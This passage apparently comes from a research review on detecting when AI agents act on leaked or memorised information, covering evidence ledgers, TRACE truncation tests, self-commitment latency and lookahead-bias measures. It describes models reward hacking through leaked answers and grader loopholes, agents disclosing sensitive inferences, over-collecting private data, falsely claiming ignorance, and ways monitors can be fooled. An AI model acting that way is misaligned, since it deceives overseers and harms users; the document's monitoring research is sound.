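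Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began in Manhattan on 7 December 2026. Much of the legal argument is about issues other than whether he used secret information. His lawyers argue that the contracts were gambling and not "swaps", a type of derivative to which federal insider trading law applies. In October, Judge Margaret Garnett said that the core of the alleged crime was an official's use of confidential information and that the swap was only part of it (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). She later refused to dismiss the case but left the swap question for trial, where it could decide three of the five charges. A week before the trial, the defence also argued that prosecutors had not linked the alleged crimes to New York (ABC News, 2026, *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*).

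The jury could therefore acquit him on most of the charges even if the original suspicion was correct. Court outcomes are the best available labels for testing an insider-trading detector, but an acquittal on these grounds would wrongly count as a false positive.

### Suspicion in hindsight

Daniel Taylor, who studies insider trading at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR in January that suspicious trades are easier to pick out afterwards than as they happen. At 9:58 pm on 2 January, Burdensome-Mix was a week-old account with a large bet on an outcome the market priced as unlikely. Nobody knows how many other accounts matched that description, because those that lost did not make the news.

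Suppose 310 new accounts in a year each put $30,000 on an outcome priced at 7 cents. Ten belong to insiders, who all win, and 300 belong to gamblers, of whom 21 win. All 310 accounts look suspicious when the bets are placed, but only 3% belong to insiders. Among the 31 winners, the share is 32%. Waiting for the result is a legitimate way to improve the odds that a suspicious account belongs to an insider, since an insider is about 14 times as likely to win as a gambler. But two thirds of the winners are still innocent, and each has a story as striking as Burdensome-Mix's.

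Hindsight also affects which details look suspicious. Once the raid was public, it seemed damning that the account was new, bet only on Venezuela and put in most of its money on the last evening. If the winner had been an old account that bought small amounts over three months, people could have called that careful concealment. An analyst who chooses the warning signs after seeing the winner can make almost any winner look guilty, and no one can calculate the false-positive rate of such a test. The remedy is to choose the warning signs in advance, apply them using only what was visible at the time, and count every account they flag, including those that lost money.

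Polymarket says it identified the trader itself and referred the matter to the Justice Department, according to the Manchester Times' *Soldier's insider trading case puts prediction markets to the test*. This would be evidence that timing alerts work in real time only if the company had flagged the account before the raid.

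## Establishing what an agent could have known at each step

A regulator rarely knows what a trader had read before placing an order, so tests for insider trading rely on the date a fact became public. If an agent's log is complete, a monitor can instead work out each action's availability time, which is the step at which the agent observed the last fact that the action required.

### The evidence ledger

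In SafeActBench, Lin and colleagues use an evidence ledger to track what the agent could have known at each step. For every action that changes something, such as a refund, they list in advance the facts the agent must have. During the run, the ledger records each fact that the task text or a tool result establishes, along with its source and the object it describes. An action is supported only if every required fact was in the ledger before the agent acted.

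In the benchmark's main example, an agent must refund a duplicate charge, C2. It needs to know that C2 is a duplicate, that it is currently eligible for a refund, and that the amount is right. Suppose the agent looks up an earlier charge, C1, at step 2 and sees that it was for $49.99. The agent checks C2's eligibility at step 3, refunds $49.99 on C2 at step 4, and opens C2's full record only at step 5.

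| Fact the refund requires | First observation that establishes it | Before the refund? |
|---|---|---|
| C2 is eligible for a refund | Step 3, eligibility check on C2 | Yes |
| C2 was for $49.99 | Step 5, full record of C2 | No |
| C2 is a duplicate | Step 5, full record of C2 | No |

The refund goes through and the amount is correct, but the ledger marks it as unsupported because the supporting information only became available at step 5. Evidence can also go out of date. If C2's status had changed after step 3, the eligibility check would no longer count. The same rule covers chains of actions, so an agent that sends the customer a refund number must use the number that this refund returned.

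Within the benchmark, the labels are fairly reliable. Reviewers from the research team checked 300 actions and disagreed with the software on 2 of the 150 it had marked as unsupported and 3 of the 150 it had marked as supported. An earlier version of the software mishandled dates and so rejected four valid runs in which the agent reached the required facts by a different route. In a timing test, such mistakes cause false alarms, because an agent that took an unexpected but permitted route to a fact appears to have known it too soon.

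Outside a benchmark, nobody has written the list of required facts, and writing one after the event is difficult. Applying a list is also difficult. Even with SafeActBench's complete task descriptions, two reviewers working separately agreed only 87% of the time on whether the agent had established a particular fact.

### How often innocent agents act too early

Agents often act before they have the facts, so an unsupported action is not strong evidence of a leak. Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), on the benchmark's 131 single-action cases. In the runs where the agent acted, it did so before completing the required investigation 37.0% to 66.9% of the time, depending on the model and harness. These agents had no hidden source of information. The median case required six lookups, and an agent that skipped even one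 would have acted too early.

The rate depends heavily on the harness. GLM-5.2 acted early in 66.9% of these runs in one harness and 46.3% in the other, so a baseline measured with the same model in a different harness could be off by about 20 percentage points.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed one decisive record from 43 of the cases, so the agent could not complete the evidence. Three combinations of model and harness still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent called the tool that should have returned the missing record, though in some runs it may have done so only after acting.

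The wording of the task also affects whether agents act. Agents were more cautious when the requester claimed to have checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, acting in 6 to 10 of the 43 runs, compared with 20 to 23 without the claim. A warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect. A baseline should therefore use exactly the same instructions as the suspicious run.

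Suppose an agent acts early in 90% of runs where it uses leaked information and in 40% of runs where it doesn't. An early action then has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If the agent uses leaked information in 2% of runs, seeing it act early raises the probability that it did so in that run to only about 4%.

### Details that are hard to guess

Early actions prove little partly because an action often doesn't reveal whether the agent knew the facts it required. An agent that knows a charge is eligible for a refund issues the same refund as one that only assumes it. A timing test should focus on facts that determine the content of the action, such as an amount, an account number or the text of a code change.

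Suppose the early action in the last example also contains a detail that turns out to be right. An agent with the leaked information would always get that detail right, but one without it would have to guess.

| Correct detail in the early action | Chance of guessing it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund is allowed | 90% | 2.5 | 5% |
| Which of four charges to refund | 25% | 9 | 16% |
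| An exact amount that the log has not yet shown | 0.1% | 2,250 | 98% |

The last row is convincing only if the 0.1% covers every innocent way of getting the amount right. Logs sometimes lose tool results, and this limits how strong the evidence can be, even when a correct guess is very unlikely. If a lost result had given the agent the amount in 1% of the innocent early runs, the chance of an innocent match would be about 1.1%, the likelihood ratio would fall to about 205, and the probability would fall to 81%.

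*Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service run in which the customer, Harper Johansson, gives an email address that the system does not recognise, then a name and postcode. The lookup tool returns the user ID `harper_johansson_2663`. An agent could guess the first part from the name, but would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the four digits. If an agent had used the full ID before the successful lookup, a lucky guess would be unlikely. The agent could still have memorised the ID, because the task comes from a public benchmark.

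### Judging support without a list of facts

Hu and colleagues generate example runs to train other models, not to detect leaks. They want to keep a decision as a training example only if it could be reconstructed from the history visible at that step, because the agent that produces an example may have private hints that the trained model will never see.

In practice, they check that the environment accepts the action, that the tool was available to the agent, and that any identifier in the action has a source earlier in the visible history. A monitor could apply the identifier check to almost any log without first listing the facts that each action requires. But the check covers only identifiers, so the early edit to the calendar library would pass if the agent had seen the name `offsets.py` in a folder listing, even though nothing had yet pointed to line 212.

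Hu and colleagues also give a mathematical measure of how much hidden information affects an agent's choices. If C is what the agent can see, Z is the private information and A is the action, the measure is the conditional mutual information

I(A; Z | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | C, Z),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the action. If the visible history leaves four charges equally likely and the private information settles which one to refund, the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 0, so the measure is 2 bits. If the agent would have chosen the same charge anyway, the measure is 0, even though the agent had the private information.

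This measure is an average over many decisions. For a single action a, the corresponding quantity is

log₂ [ p(a | c, z) / p(a | c) ],

where c is the visible history and z the private information. If the monitor estimates p(a | c) from agents that had no access to z, this is simply the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so 2 bits means a ratio of 4 and 10 bits a ratio of about 1,000. The formula does not remove the need for a baseline, because the monitor still has to find out how often an agent would take the action on the visible history alone. Hu and colleagues themselves caution that a decision can fail their identifier check without the private information having made any difference.

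Another approach is to have a language model judge each step. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, built a monitor that works as follows:

1. Before the run, a language model reads the task and lists what the agent has to accomplish and what evidence would show that it has done so.
2. At each step, the model fills in a fixed form about the latest action, including whether the evidence so far supports it and whether it goes beyond the task.
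3. Fixed rules turn the form into three scores between 0 and 1, for departure from the agent's role, its goal and its evidence.
4. Further rules combine the scores over time and decide whether to intervene.

He and colleagues first tried nine measures that look at one step at a time, such as how uncertain a model is about the action. The best had an AUC of 73.5%, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen harmless one 73.5% of the time, where 50% is chance. When a language model scored the same finished runs for role, goal and evidence, the AUC was above 97%. Whether an action is suspicious depends on what came before it, and the action alone shows too little of that.

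With the two larger language models tested, the live monitor had an F1 score (which combines sensitivity and precision) above 93% on runs that drifted from the task. Its "benign coverage" was at least 95.8%, presumably the share of harmless runs it left alone. If so, it could flag up to 4.2% of harmless runs. At that upper limit, if 2% of runs drifted, fewer than a third of its alerts would be correct, even if it caught every run that drifted.

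The monitor is also poorly suited to detecting leaks, because it looks for agents that stray from the task. An agent with a leaked answer may do exactly what the user asked, so only the evidence score would change. Language-model judges can also rely on the wrong clues. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, describes monitors that relied on names revealing each agent's role. Without those names, the monitors' F1 score fell by 8 to 18 points.

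For most logs, the identifier check is probably the best place to start, because it takes little work and the details it flags are often hard to guess. Listing every required fact takes much more work and makes sense only for the few actions that remain suspicious.

### Conclusions drawn from permitted pieces

A fact can be absent from the log and still follow from what the agent has read. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent preparing an expense report. It reads a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. Together these records suggest that the user may be looking for a new job, though this isn't written in any of them. The agent then mentions this in a report that goes to the user's manager.

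The researchers built 1,000 artificial cases of this kind. In each one, no single tool result supports the sensitive conclusion, but a combination of two to five does. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and revealed the conclusion in 88.6% of cases, although nobody had asked for it. This shows that models readily combine the pieces once they have them all. The figure does not measure how often agents deduce secrets in ordinary work, because the researchers put a piece of the secret into every record that the task required.

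A monitor therefore needs to find the earliest step at which the agent had enough pieces. Call a set of observations M sufficient if together they support the fact. Then

availability step = the minimum, over all sufficient sets M, of the step at which the last piece of M arrived.

Suppose the charge, the calendar entry, the contact card and the web search arrive at steps 2, 3, 5 and 8. An agent that mentions a job search at step 6 looks suspicious if the conclusion requires all four, because it could not have drawn that conclusion before step 8. If the first three are enough for a reasonable inference, the agent could have made it at step 5, and the remark is not suspicious.

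Checking every combination of tool results by hand is impractical, since 30 results form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. A monitor could instead give another model the records up to a given step and ask what can be inferred from them. An open question, such as what the records suggest about the user's plans, is safer than asking whether they support a particular secret, because a model that has been told the secret may find hints of it in unrelated records.

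A conclusion that an agent reaches this way can still be out of scope, as it was for the manager who received the expense report. Since there is no leak to find, the remedy is to restrict which records the agent can combine or what it may disclose.

### Reading more than the task requires

Agents also learn facts they don't need by reading too much. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,182 test cases with a defined minimum scope, meaning the sources, fields and time period that are enough to complete the task. In some cases, the agent can request either the two laboratory results it needs or the patient's entire record. Ten models, the newest of them GPT-5.1, acquired sensitive data outside the minimum scope in 6.8% to 52.0% of cases. Models that completed more tasks tended to acquire more unnecessary data (rank correlation 0.82).

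An evidence ledger for a timing test must include everything the tools returned, whether or not the task required it. Suppose an agent requests a patient's full record at step 3 and uses the home address from it at step 9. If the ledger listed only the laboratory results the task required, it would show no source for the address, and the agent would appear to have used leaked information. The full log shows that the address came from the record. Checking whether the agent was allowed to read the address does not require a timing test.

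Even a complete record of tool results does not account for everything an agent can say. After each task, Zhang and colleagues switched off the agent's tools and asked it a question about the protected information. Every model disclosed the information more often than the log recorded it acquiring any. The gap ranged from 3.6 to 17.2 percentage points, so at least that share of cases involved a disclosure with no recorded acquisition. Some of these answers were probably inferences from permitted data. Others may have been lucky guesses in reply to a leading question, since the researchers counted a correct confirmation as a disclosure. An investigator who questioned an agent this way after a run could easily mistake such answers for signs of a leak.

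### Records that trading agents lack

Ren and colleagues examined which records published studies of trading agents keep. They consider five necessary to reconstruct a decision: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from each order to the intent behind it, the model's version and settings, and any human approval or override. No study keeps more than three. This is only indirect evidence of what firms keep, and one person classified the studies, often from summaries.

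The survey ranks ten kinds of record by how often studies keep them. Five of these matter most for a timing test:

| Record | Rank | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped inputs | 2nd | The monitor can't establish when a fact was available |
| Messages between agents | 4th | A fact received from another agent seems to have no source |
| Changes to the agent's memory | 6th | A fact learned in an earlier run seems to have no source |
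| Link from order to intent | 7th | The monitor can't tell which facts the order relied on |
| Exchange or broker records | 9th | Only the firm's or agent's own record shows when it traded |

Time-stamped inputs are less useful than their rank suggests. Ren and colleagues count a study as having them if it controls which data were available on each date. Controlling the data this way is enough for a test in calendar time, but it does not show what the agent had read before placing a particular order. The agent's written reasoning ranks first, but it is the agent's own account and may be wrong.

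Memory is the gap most likely to mislead a timing test. In the survey's invented example, an agent reads a false headline on Day 1 about an upgrade of Nvidia's shares. It stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive and buys shares on Day 3 and Day 5. The log for Day 5 may not contain the headline. If Nvidia had announced good news on Day 6, the Day 5 purchase would have looked like the result of a leak. To find the real cause, the monitor would need a record linking the purchase to the stored belief and the belief to the headline. Ren and colleagues propose such links, but they found no agent design that records which beliefs later decisions relied on.

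The records must also survive until the reveal time. The EU's AI Act requires providers and users of high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but it does not list algorithmic trading as high-risk. US brokers must store electronic records in a form that cannot be overwritten, or keep an audit trail that lets them restore the originals. According to Ren and colleagues, neither rule makes clear whether firms must keep an agent's prompts, the documents it retrieved or the changes to its memory. If a firm deleted those after six months, and a takeover was announced seven months after an agent bought shares, a monitor could no longer check what the agent knew when it bought them.

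## Measuring how early an agent reaches the answer

An evidence ledger shows the earliest step at which an agent could have known a fact, but not when the agent settled on its answer. A model that starts with a leaked answer can write a page of plausible reasoning it doesn't need. If someone cuts the reasoning off after two lines and asks for the answer, this model can still give it, while a model that is solving the problem usually can't. Two recent methods measure this difference. For agents that use tools, a similar measure is how much they inspect before making the right change.

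### Cutting the reasoning short

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, introduced TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). They designed it to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a leaked answer or a flaw in the grading instead of solving the task. It works as follows:

1. Let the model answer normally and save its written reasoning.
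2. Cut the reasoning at several points, for example after 20%, 40% and 60% of its length.
3. After each cut, insert the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, so that the model has to answer at once.
4. Grade the forced answers. In mathematics, the researchers took five answers per cut and recorded the share that earned the reward. In coding, they took one program and recorded the share of tests it passed.
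5. Plot the reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve.
6. Flag the response if the area is above a threshold.

Suppose two models both solve a mathematics problem, one honestly and one with a leaked answer:

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, honest model | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
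| Reward, model with the leak | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To get the area, add up the rewards, counting the first and last at half their value, and multiply by the gap between cuts:

honest: 0.2 × (0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.30

with the leak: 0.2 × (0.4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.98.

The threshold is the model's average score before the training that may have taught it to cheat. If that average were 0.40, TRACE would flag only the second response. If the model already used leaked answers before that training, the threshold would be too high and the test would miss some cheating. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on questions known to contain no leak, but did not test this.

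They planted four loopholes:

| | Leak in the prompt | Flaw in the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer precedes the question, as if it were the problem's number | Any negative number counts as correct |
| Coding | The prompt includes the solution and tells the model not to use it, or to admit it if it does | Any program containing the word "else" passes |

Only the leaks in the prompt resemble out-of-scope information. One question, about triangles formed by the corners of a cube, began with its answer, "24". The model wrote down a wrong intermediate result and appeared to correct itself at the end, but when forced to answer early, it could already give 24.

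The researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models (up to 14 billion parameters) and a Llama model until they scored better with the loopholes than without. To find out which responses depended on a leak, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model failed.

### What the reported gains measure

Wang, Joshi and colleagues report that TRACE improved the F1 score for identifying responses that used a loophole by over 65% in mathematics and over 30% in coding, compared with larger Qwen2.5 models that read the reasoning and judged whether it showed cheating. F1 also penalizes false alarms, so a 65% gain does not mean that TRACE caught 65% more cheating. It is unclear whether the figures are relative gains or percentage points. A relative gain of 65% would raise an F1 score of 0.50 to about 0.83, while a gain of 65 points would take it above the maximum of 1.

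For a model trained with a leak in every mathematics problem, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor that read the reasoning. In coding, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the other monitor scored below 0.1. TRACE therefore made many detection errors in coding, and its lead there was large mostly because the other monitor found almost nothing.

TRACE did less well in a later comparison. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested it on models that were just beginning to cheat, when detection is most useful. Its F1 score was about 0.6 on coding and on multiple-choice logic questions, and at most 0.53 early in mathematics training. The researchers were promoting a rival method, which scored about 0.8 on coding and logic, but one of them had also worked on TRACE. The rival method calculates how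 the model's parameters would have to change to make a response more likely, so it requires access to those parameters.

Reading the model's reasoning is still worthwhile because it works better when the leak takes effort to use. Replacing a leaked "12" with "3×3+3" forced the model to write out more of the calculation, and the monitor caught the model more often.

### Using the model's own answer instead of a grader

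TRACE needs a grader, which an investigator may not have. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, compare the forced answers with the model's own final answer instead. If the full reasoning has T tokens (words or parts of words), they define

c(t) = share of forced answers after t tokens that match the final answer,

latency = the smallest t/T at which c(t) is at least 0.8.

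One way to measure latency is to cut the reasoning every 30 tokens and force the model to answer five times at each cut. The latency is the position of the first cut at which at least four of the five answers match, divided by the total length of the reasoning. A model that settles on its answer 300 tokens into 400 tokens of reasoning has a latency of 0.75.

The test used one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and 50 school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The model solved each problem twice, once normally and once with a hint in the prompt that gave the answer. The median latency was 0.727 without the hint and 0.032 with it. In 43 of the 50 pairs, the model settled on its answer later without the hint. The difference was clearer in the 40 pairs where both answers were correct, so wrong answers alone do not explain it.

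With the best cut-off, latency classified 89% of the 100 responses correctly. If the test were equally accurate on hinted and honest responses, it would catch 89% of the hinted ones and flag 11% of the honest ones. If only 2% of responses were hinted, about 14% of its alerts would be correct. That figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same responses. Shen and colleagues describe early commitment as a reason to look more closely, not as proof.

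Doing without a grader also has drawbacks. If any negative number earns the reward, a cheating model might answer −22 on one attempt and −1 on the next. TRACE would count both as successes, but self-commitment latency would count the difference as a sign that the model had not settled on an answer. Conversely, a model that settles on a wrong guess at the start would have a latency as short as if it had a leaked answer.

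### When the leaked text is missing from the log

In both methods, the leaked answer stays in the prompt while the model gives its forced answers. This is realistic for an auditor who has the whole prompt but has not noticed that the "problem number" is the solution. If the leaked text is missing from the log, the auditor has to rebuild the prompt without it. The forced answers will then become correct only late in the run, and a run that used a leak will look honest.

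When an agent uses an answer before it appears in the log, the auditor can measure how often the same model would produce that answer anyway. Suppose an agent refunds exactly $49.99 at step 4, before the log shows any amount. The auditor gives the same model the logged history up to step 4, lets it continue 100 times, and counts how often it produces $49.99. That frequency is the baseline for the likelihood ratio. It accounts for every innocent explanation at once, because the same model has the same memory and reasoning ability. If none of the 100 attempts produces $49.99, the true rate is probably below 3%, but the auditor can't conclude that it is zero.

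### Exploration before the first correct edit

We can measure how early an agent reaches the answer, without relying on its written reasoning, by counting the exploratory tool calls it makes before its first correct edit. An agent normally lists folders, searches and reads files before changing code. In the calendar run, the agent made two exploratory calls, one to list a folder and one to look at the documentation.

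The monitor first needs a definition of a correct edit. Comparing each of the agent's edits with the maintainers' fix is simple but misses valid fixes written differently. Running the hidden tests after each edit is more reliable, although a fix that needs several edits passes only after the last one.

Each agent needs its own baseline. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. An agent built on Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on every task, while one built on Claude 4 Sonnet waited until about step 9.5, whether the fix was small or large. The analysis focused on the first ten steps, which may have partly limited the second figure. Agents that edited later also solved more tasks (rank correlation 0.68), so an early edit is usually a sign of haste rather than hidden knowledge. The study counted first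 edits whether or not they were correct, so it does not show how often an agent without hidden knowledge makes a correct edit early.

The base rate can come from actual runs. Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 downloaded the task's own code repository in 25 of 642 runs (3.9%) when it had internet access. The other percentages below are invented:

| | Hasty agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
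| Edits by step 4 without a leak | 90% | 5% |
| Share of those edits that are correct | 5% | 30% |
| Early correct edit without a leak | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Early correct edit with a leak | 60% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio | 13 | 40 |
| Probability of a leak after an early correct edit | 35% | 62% |

The same edit at the same step is weak evidence against one agent and fairly strong evidence against the other.

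Researchers could test the measure on runs whose dependence on a leak is already known. Dan and colleagues mention a separate repair of their benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which 186 of one model's passes became failures once leaks were blocked, while only 15 failures became passes. Most of the 186 original passes therefore probably depended on leaked material. If exploration before the first correct edit is a useful signal, it should be shorter in those runs than in runs that passed both times.

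*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes a closer equivalent of TRACE for agents, which restarts a coding agent from successive points in a run and records how often it goes on to succeed. The study used this method to find where each of 47 failed runs of 40 to 100 steps went wrong. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through. A monitor looking for a leak could instead search for a sudden rise in the success rate at a step where nothing in the log explains it. This would take a lot of compute, because eight restarts from every step of a 75-step run would mean 600 partial runs.

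### Early answers with an innocent cause

An easy problem needs little reasoning, so even a model that doesn't use a leak may be able to answer it almost immediately. If its rewards at the six cuts were 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the area would be 0.92, close to the 0.98 in the example with the leak. The right baseline is the same model on the same problem without the leak, which is why Shen and colleagues used pairs. If the investigator doesn't know where the leak was, problems of similar difficulty are the next best baseline.

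Some models also keep writing long after they have found the answer. If a model solves a problem in 500 words and then writes another 1,500 to check its work, it has the answer a quarter of the way through. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest comparing the trained model with its earlier version on questions without loopholes, to see how much of the rise in score comes from this habit.

When there are only a few possible answers, guessing raises the whole curve. On a question with four options, a model that would otherwise have scored zero at the first cut gets 0.25 by chance. The honest model's area in the earlier example would rise from 0.30 to

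0.25 + 0.75 × 0.30 ≈ 0.48,

which is above the threshold of 0.40. The baseline should therefore come from questions with the same number of options and the same distribution of right answers, since a model may have learned that one option is correct more often.

Models also guess on questions that aren't multiple-choice. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for correct answers that models had reached by guessing, searching or trying candidates instead of deriving them. The share of such solutions rose from 2.2% on common problems to 37.4% on HLE, a collection of very hard expert questions. One model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried primes nearby. A model that finds a candidate first and justifies it later will seem to reach the answer early even if nothing leaked,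 especially when the answer is short and easy to check. The baseline should therefore match the suspicious problem in answer format as well as difficulty.

A model that memorised the answer in training produces the same curve as one that saw a leaked answer, because in both cases it has the answer before it writes anything. The baseline must come from equally difficult problems published after the model's training, and distinguishing memorisation from a leak requires separate tests.

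### Reasoning that never appears in writing

If a model writes no reasoning, there is nothing to cut. Wang, Joshi and colleagues had to leave one small model out of a coding test because it had learned to exploit the grader without writing any reasoning. Stronger models may write out reasoning they don't need, which is a less obvious problem. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to school mathematics problems often came with invalid reasoning, even though the experiment gave the models no reason to hide anything.

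The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked this problem in its tests of new models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the researchers expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). According to a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any working, while the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

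This probably makes both truncation tests useless for school mathematics with the strongest models. The problems that Shen and colleagues used take a strong student a few minutes at most, so a current model could often answer them without any written reasoning. Its latency would be close to zero with or without the hint. The tests might still work on problems that take a student several hours, but another jump of the same size would move the limit from 40 minutes to more than four hours. Before relying on either test, an investigator should measure what the model can solve without written reasoning and use only harder problems.

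Training might slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a way to train models to put more information about their later actions in their written reasoning, which made their behaviour easier to predict. This helps a monitor that reads the reasoning, but it helps a truncation test only if the model also comes to depend on what it writes, because a model can describe its answer in full without needing the description. Training a model to score well on TRACE itself would be risky. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that the model would learn to use the shortcut only at the end of its reasoning, where the test would miss it.

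Counting exploratory calls should remain useful for longer, because an agent can't work out by silent reasoning facts that exist only in the environment, such as the digits in a customer's ID. But an agent could inflate the count by opening a dozen files before making an edit it had already chosen, and better models may need to read fewer files to guess where a bug is.

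## Separating leaked information from memorised training data

When a trading agent is tested on old news, a purchase based on memorised training data would look the same as one based on a leak. For example, an agent might read the headlines for 28 July 2020 and buy shares in Kodak, which more than quadrupled the next day. If a human trader had done this in 2020, a regulator would have asked who tipped them off. But the agent's developers trained its model years later, on text that probably included articles about the price rise, so the agent may have remembered it.

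The same doubt applies to any timing test that uses events from before the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. The effect can be large. *Profit Mirage*, a study cited by Ren and colleagues, found that the Sharpe ratios of trading agents (return relative to risk) fell by 51% to 62% after the cutoff.

### Asking about a date and nothing else

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, revised in June 2026, measure how strongly a model recalls a particular day. They give Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta with a stated cutoff of December 2023, only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date. The model has to say whether the share price went up or down that day, or answer "unknown". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers can read off the probability of each answer directly. They define

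lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down).

Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares rose about 318% the following day. Given only Kodak's name and the date 29 July 2020, the model put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up". It had seen no headline, so this confidence came from training. If a researcher had shown it the loan headline and asked for a forecast, a correct answer would have been weak evidence of its ability to interpret news.

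Lookahead propensity measures whether the model gives an answer, not whether the answer is right. A model that put 50% on "up" and 50% on "down" would score 1. Gao and colleagues therefore also checked the direction, and found that P(up) − P(down) predicted returns only in the half of cases with the highest propensity.

### The interaction term

A model could remember a price rise and still ignore that memory when it judges a headline. To test for this, the researchers had the model label 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. They then fitted the regression

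next-day return = b·F + c·L + d·(F × L) + company and date effects + error,

where F is the forecast and L is the lookahead propensity. The effect of a forecast that is one step better is b + d·L, so the interaction term d measures how much more accurate the forecasts are on days the model seems to remember. If the model never used its memory, d should be about zero. The estimates were b = 0.141 and d = 0.162:

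| Lookahead propensity | Extra next-day return per step of the forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.141 percentage points |
| 0.414 (average) | 0.208 |
| 1 | 0.303 |

Increasing L by one standard deviation (0.415) adds 0.415 × 0.162 = 0.067 percentage points to the forecast's effect, or about 32% of its usual 0.209. The average of L is almost the same as its standard deviation, so about a third of the average effect would disappear if the model remembered nothing, provided that the interaction is entirely due to memory.

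Lookahead propensity peaked in 2020, at an average of about 0.88, and share prices were unusually volatile that year. Headlines probably move prices more in volatile periods, which would make d positive even if the model never used its memory.

### The post-cutoff placebo

To rule out such explanations, Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis on 7,568 headlines from 2024. This is a placebo test, because the model could not have memorised price movements that happened after its training data ended. Lookahead propensity fell to almost zero, and never exceeded 0.0001 in 7,806 queries. This is good evidence that the measure depends on what was in the training data. The interaction's t-statistic also fell from 3.64 to 1.06, which is not statistically significant.

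The second result is much weaker evidence because L hardly varied in 2024, which made the interaction hard to estimate. The estimate for that year is 0.058 percentage points per standard deviation, close to the earlier 0.067, but its margin of error is about 0.11. The data are therefore compatible both with no interaction and with one as large as before.

Part of the placebo test failed in the researchers' second application, which predicts companies' capital spending from earnings calls. Tiny differences between P(up) and P(down) still predicted spending after the training cutoff (t = 2.98), when the model could not have seen the figures. One possible reason is that this regression compared different companies in the same industry, and the model may assign a slightly higher P(up) to companies that always invest heavily.

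Comparing a model's performance before and after its cutoff is also unreliable. The headline forecasts had twice as much effect in 2024 as before (0.436 against 0.209), whereas fading memory would have reduced the effect. By contrast, Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, found that performance fell even without memorisation. They scored five leading models on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, probably because a model knows more about the background to events soon after its cutoff than to later ones.

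Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden drop in performance at a model's cutoff, since background knowledge should go out of date gradually. On dated programming problems, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9 percentage points at its cutoff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9.5 points at its own, relative to models with later cutoffs. Neither showed a significant drop at the other dates tested.

They also show that even a faint memory of an outcome can greatly reduce a model's forecasting error. Suppose a model would give an event a 60% chance without remembering the outcome, and a vague memory that it happened raises this to 80%. The forecast moves only halfway to the truth, but its squared error falls by three quarters, from 0.16 to 0.04.

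### When "unknown" is not true

A low lookahead propensity does not prove that a model has forgotten an event. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang et al., 2026) tested models on dated US financial facts, where guessing would be right about 27% of the time. When GPT-5 had to choose answers about facts it had said it did not know, it was right 61% of the time. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, but its answer of $55.51 was correct.

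Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite mistake and went on claiming to know facts until early 2023, although its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. Some of the recall that lookahead propensity measures in those years may therefore be false confidence. An auditor can avoid both problems by removing the "unknown" option and counting how often the forced answer is right.

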